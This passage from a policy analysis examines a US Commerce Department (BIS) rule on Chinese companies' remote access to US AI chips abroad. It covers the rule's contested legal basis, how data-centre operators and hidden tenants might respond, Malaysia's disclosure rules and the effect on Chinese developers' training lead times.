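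The legal basis for this is uncertain. BIS said for years that computing services were outside its rules, and it backed a bill to bring them inside. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift. An operator could argue that it transfers nothing when a tenant logs in. An operator that misses the deadline will also only "face future export restrictions", which is a weak threat to a company that has all the chips it wants and expects to rent them out for several more years.

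Most large operators, by contrast, want the next generation of chips and depend on Nvidia and its partners for software and repairs. The new checks on suppliers make it difficult for them to keep an undeclared Chinese tenant in one building while ordering racks for another. Giving up the tenant may also cost them little, because the market is so tight that they could probably rent the same chips to someone else within weeks.

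BIS has also increased the risk for operators that had such tenants in the past. It now claims that the 2023 rule always required a license when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power, and it tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing. Still, an operator that applies for a 90-day license has to describe its Chinese business to the agency that might penalize it, so some may prefer to end the contracts quietly.

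Nvidia reportedly told its cloud partners to keep at least 51 percent of their services for non-Chinese firms, which would have put them just on the safe side of that test. It does not help them stay under the new threshold. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a 49 percent share for Chinese tenants would be 4,900 H100s, more than six times the limit.

Hidden tenants are harder to deal with, but hiding becomes more difficult as the cluster grows. A front company could rent 758 H100s without attracting attention, because at Colossus 1's power use they would draw only about one megawatt on a 100 MW campus. The smaller target would draw up to 140 MW and cost about $2.4 billion a year at the rents quoted earlier. If a start-up with no known revenue paid that bill, its landlord, the landlord's lenders and Nvidia would have obvious reason to ask where the money came from.

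The rule can therefore probably end most large, open leases to Chinese companies, even on chips installed before it took effect, provided that Washington withholds new chips from operators that ignore it. It is much less likely to stop scattered leases of a few thousand chips, which are enough for runs like those DePue found but far below the smaller target.

### Responses to the rule

The rule came out a few days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid a scandal over Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes it as the first policy response to the scandal. But officials had disagreed about remote access for some time. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of a split within the government. Such a split could later affect who gets licenses,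 since the same administration will decide.

Nvidia may lose few sales in the short run, because customers already waiting for its chips can buy the ones that no longer go to overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

Malaysia had begun to tighten its own rules shortly before BIS acted. Its trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures could help expose missing chips, for example if a site imported 10,000 accelerators but drew only enough power for 3,000. The figures would not show who was using the chips.

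Beijing had threatened countermeasures, and the trade truce runs out five weeks before the deadline for existing operators, so the rule could still become a bargaining chip. BIS can also amend it after the comment period. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues for the industry.

### What happens to the lead time?

A tenant that was already training when the rule took effect has 90 days before its landlord needs a license. A 145-day run that started on November 19 would end on April 13, almost eight weeks after that deadline. To finish in time, the tenant would need about 161,000 H100e instead of 100,000. It could then take the model home, and the rule removes the Diffusion Rule's unused control on exporting model weights.

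A new tenant's wait depends on the license, and BIS has not said how long a decision will take. The first H200s reached China eight months after Nvidia applied to supply Tencent, though Beijing caused part of that delay. If a lease took as long to approve, a developer that found an available cluster in December 2026 would be ready to train after about 11 months instead of three. If the cluster was still being built, the landlord could apply in the meantime, and a license that arrived before the chips were due to ship would not delay the schedule.

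A refusal would delay a developer far more than a slow approval. BIS approved about a quarter of the H200s that companies asked to send to China, also under case-by-case review, but that share is a poor guide to approvals under a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models. A developer without a license would have to go back to Huawei or smugglers for chips, and if it got a quarter of either supply, it would wait roughly 10 to 21 months to reach the smaller target.
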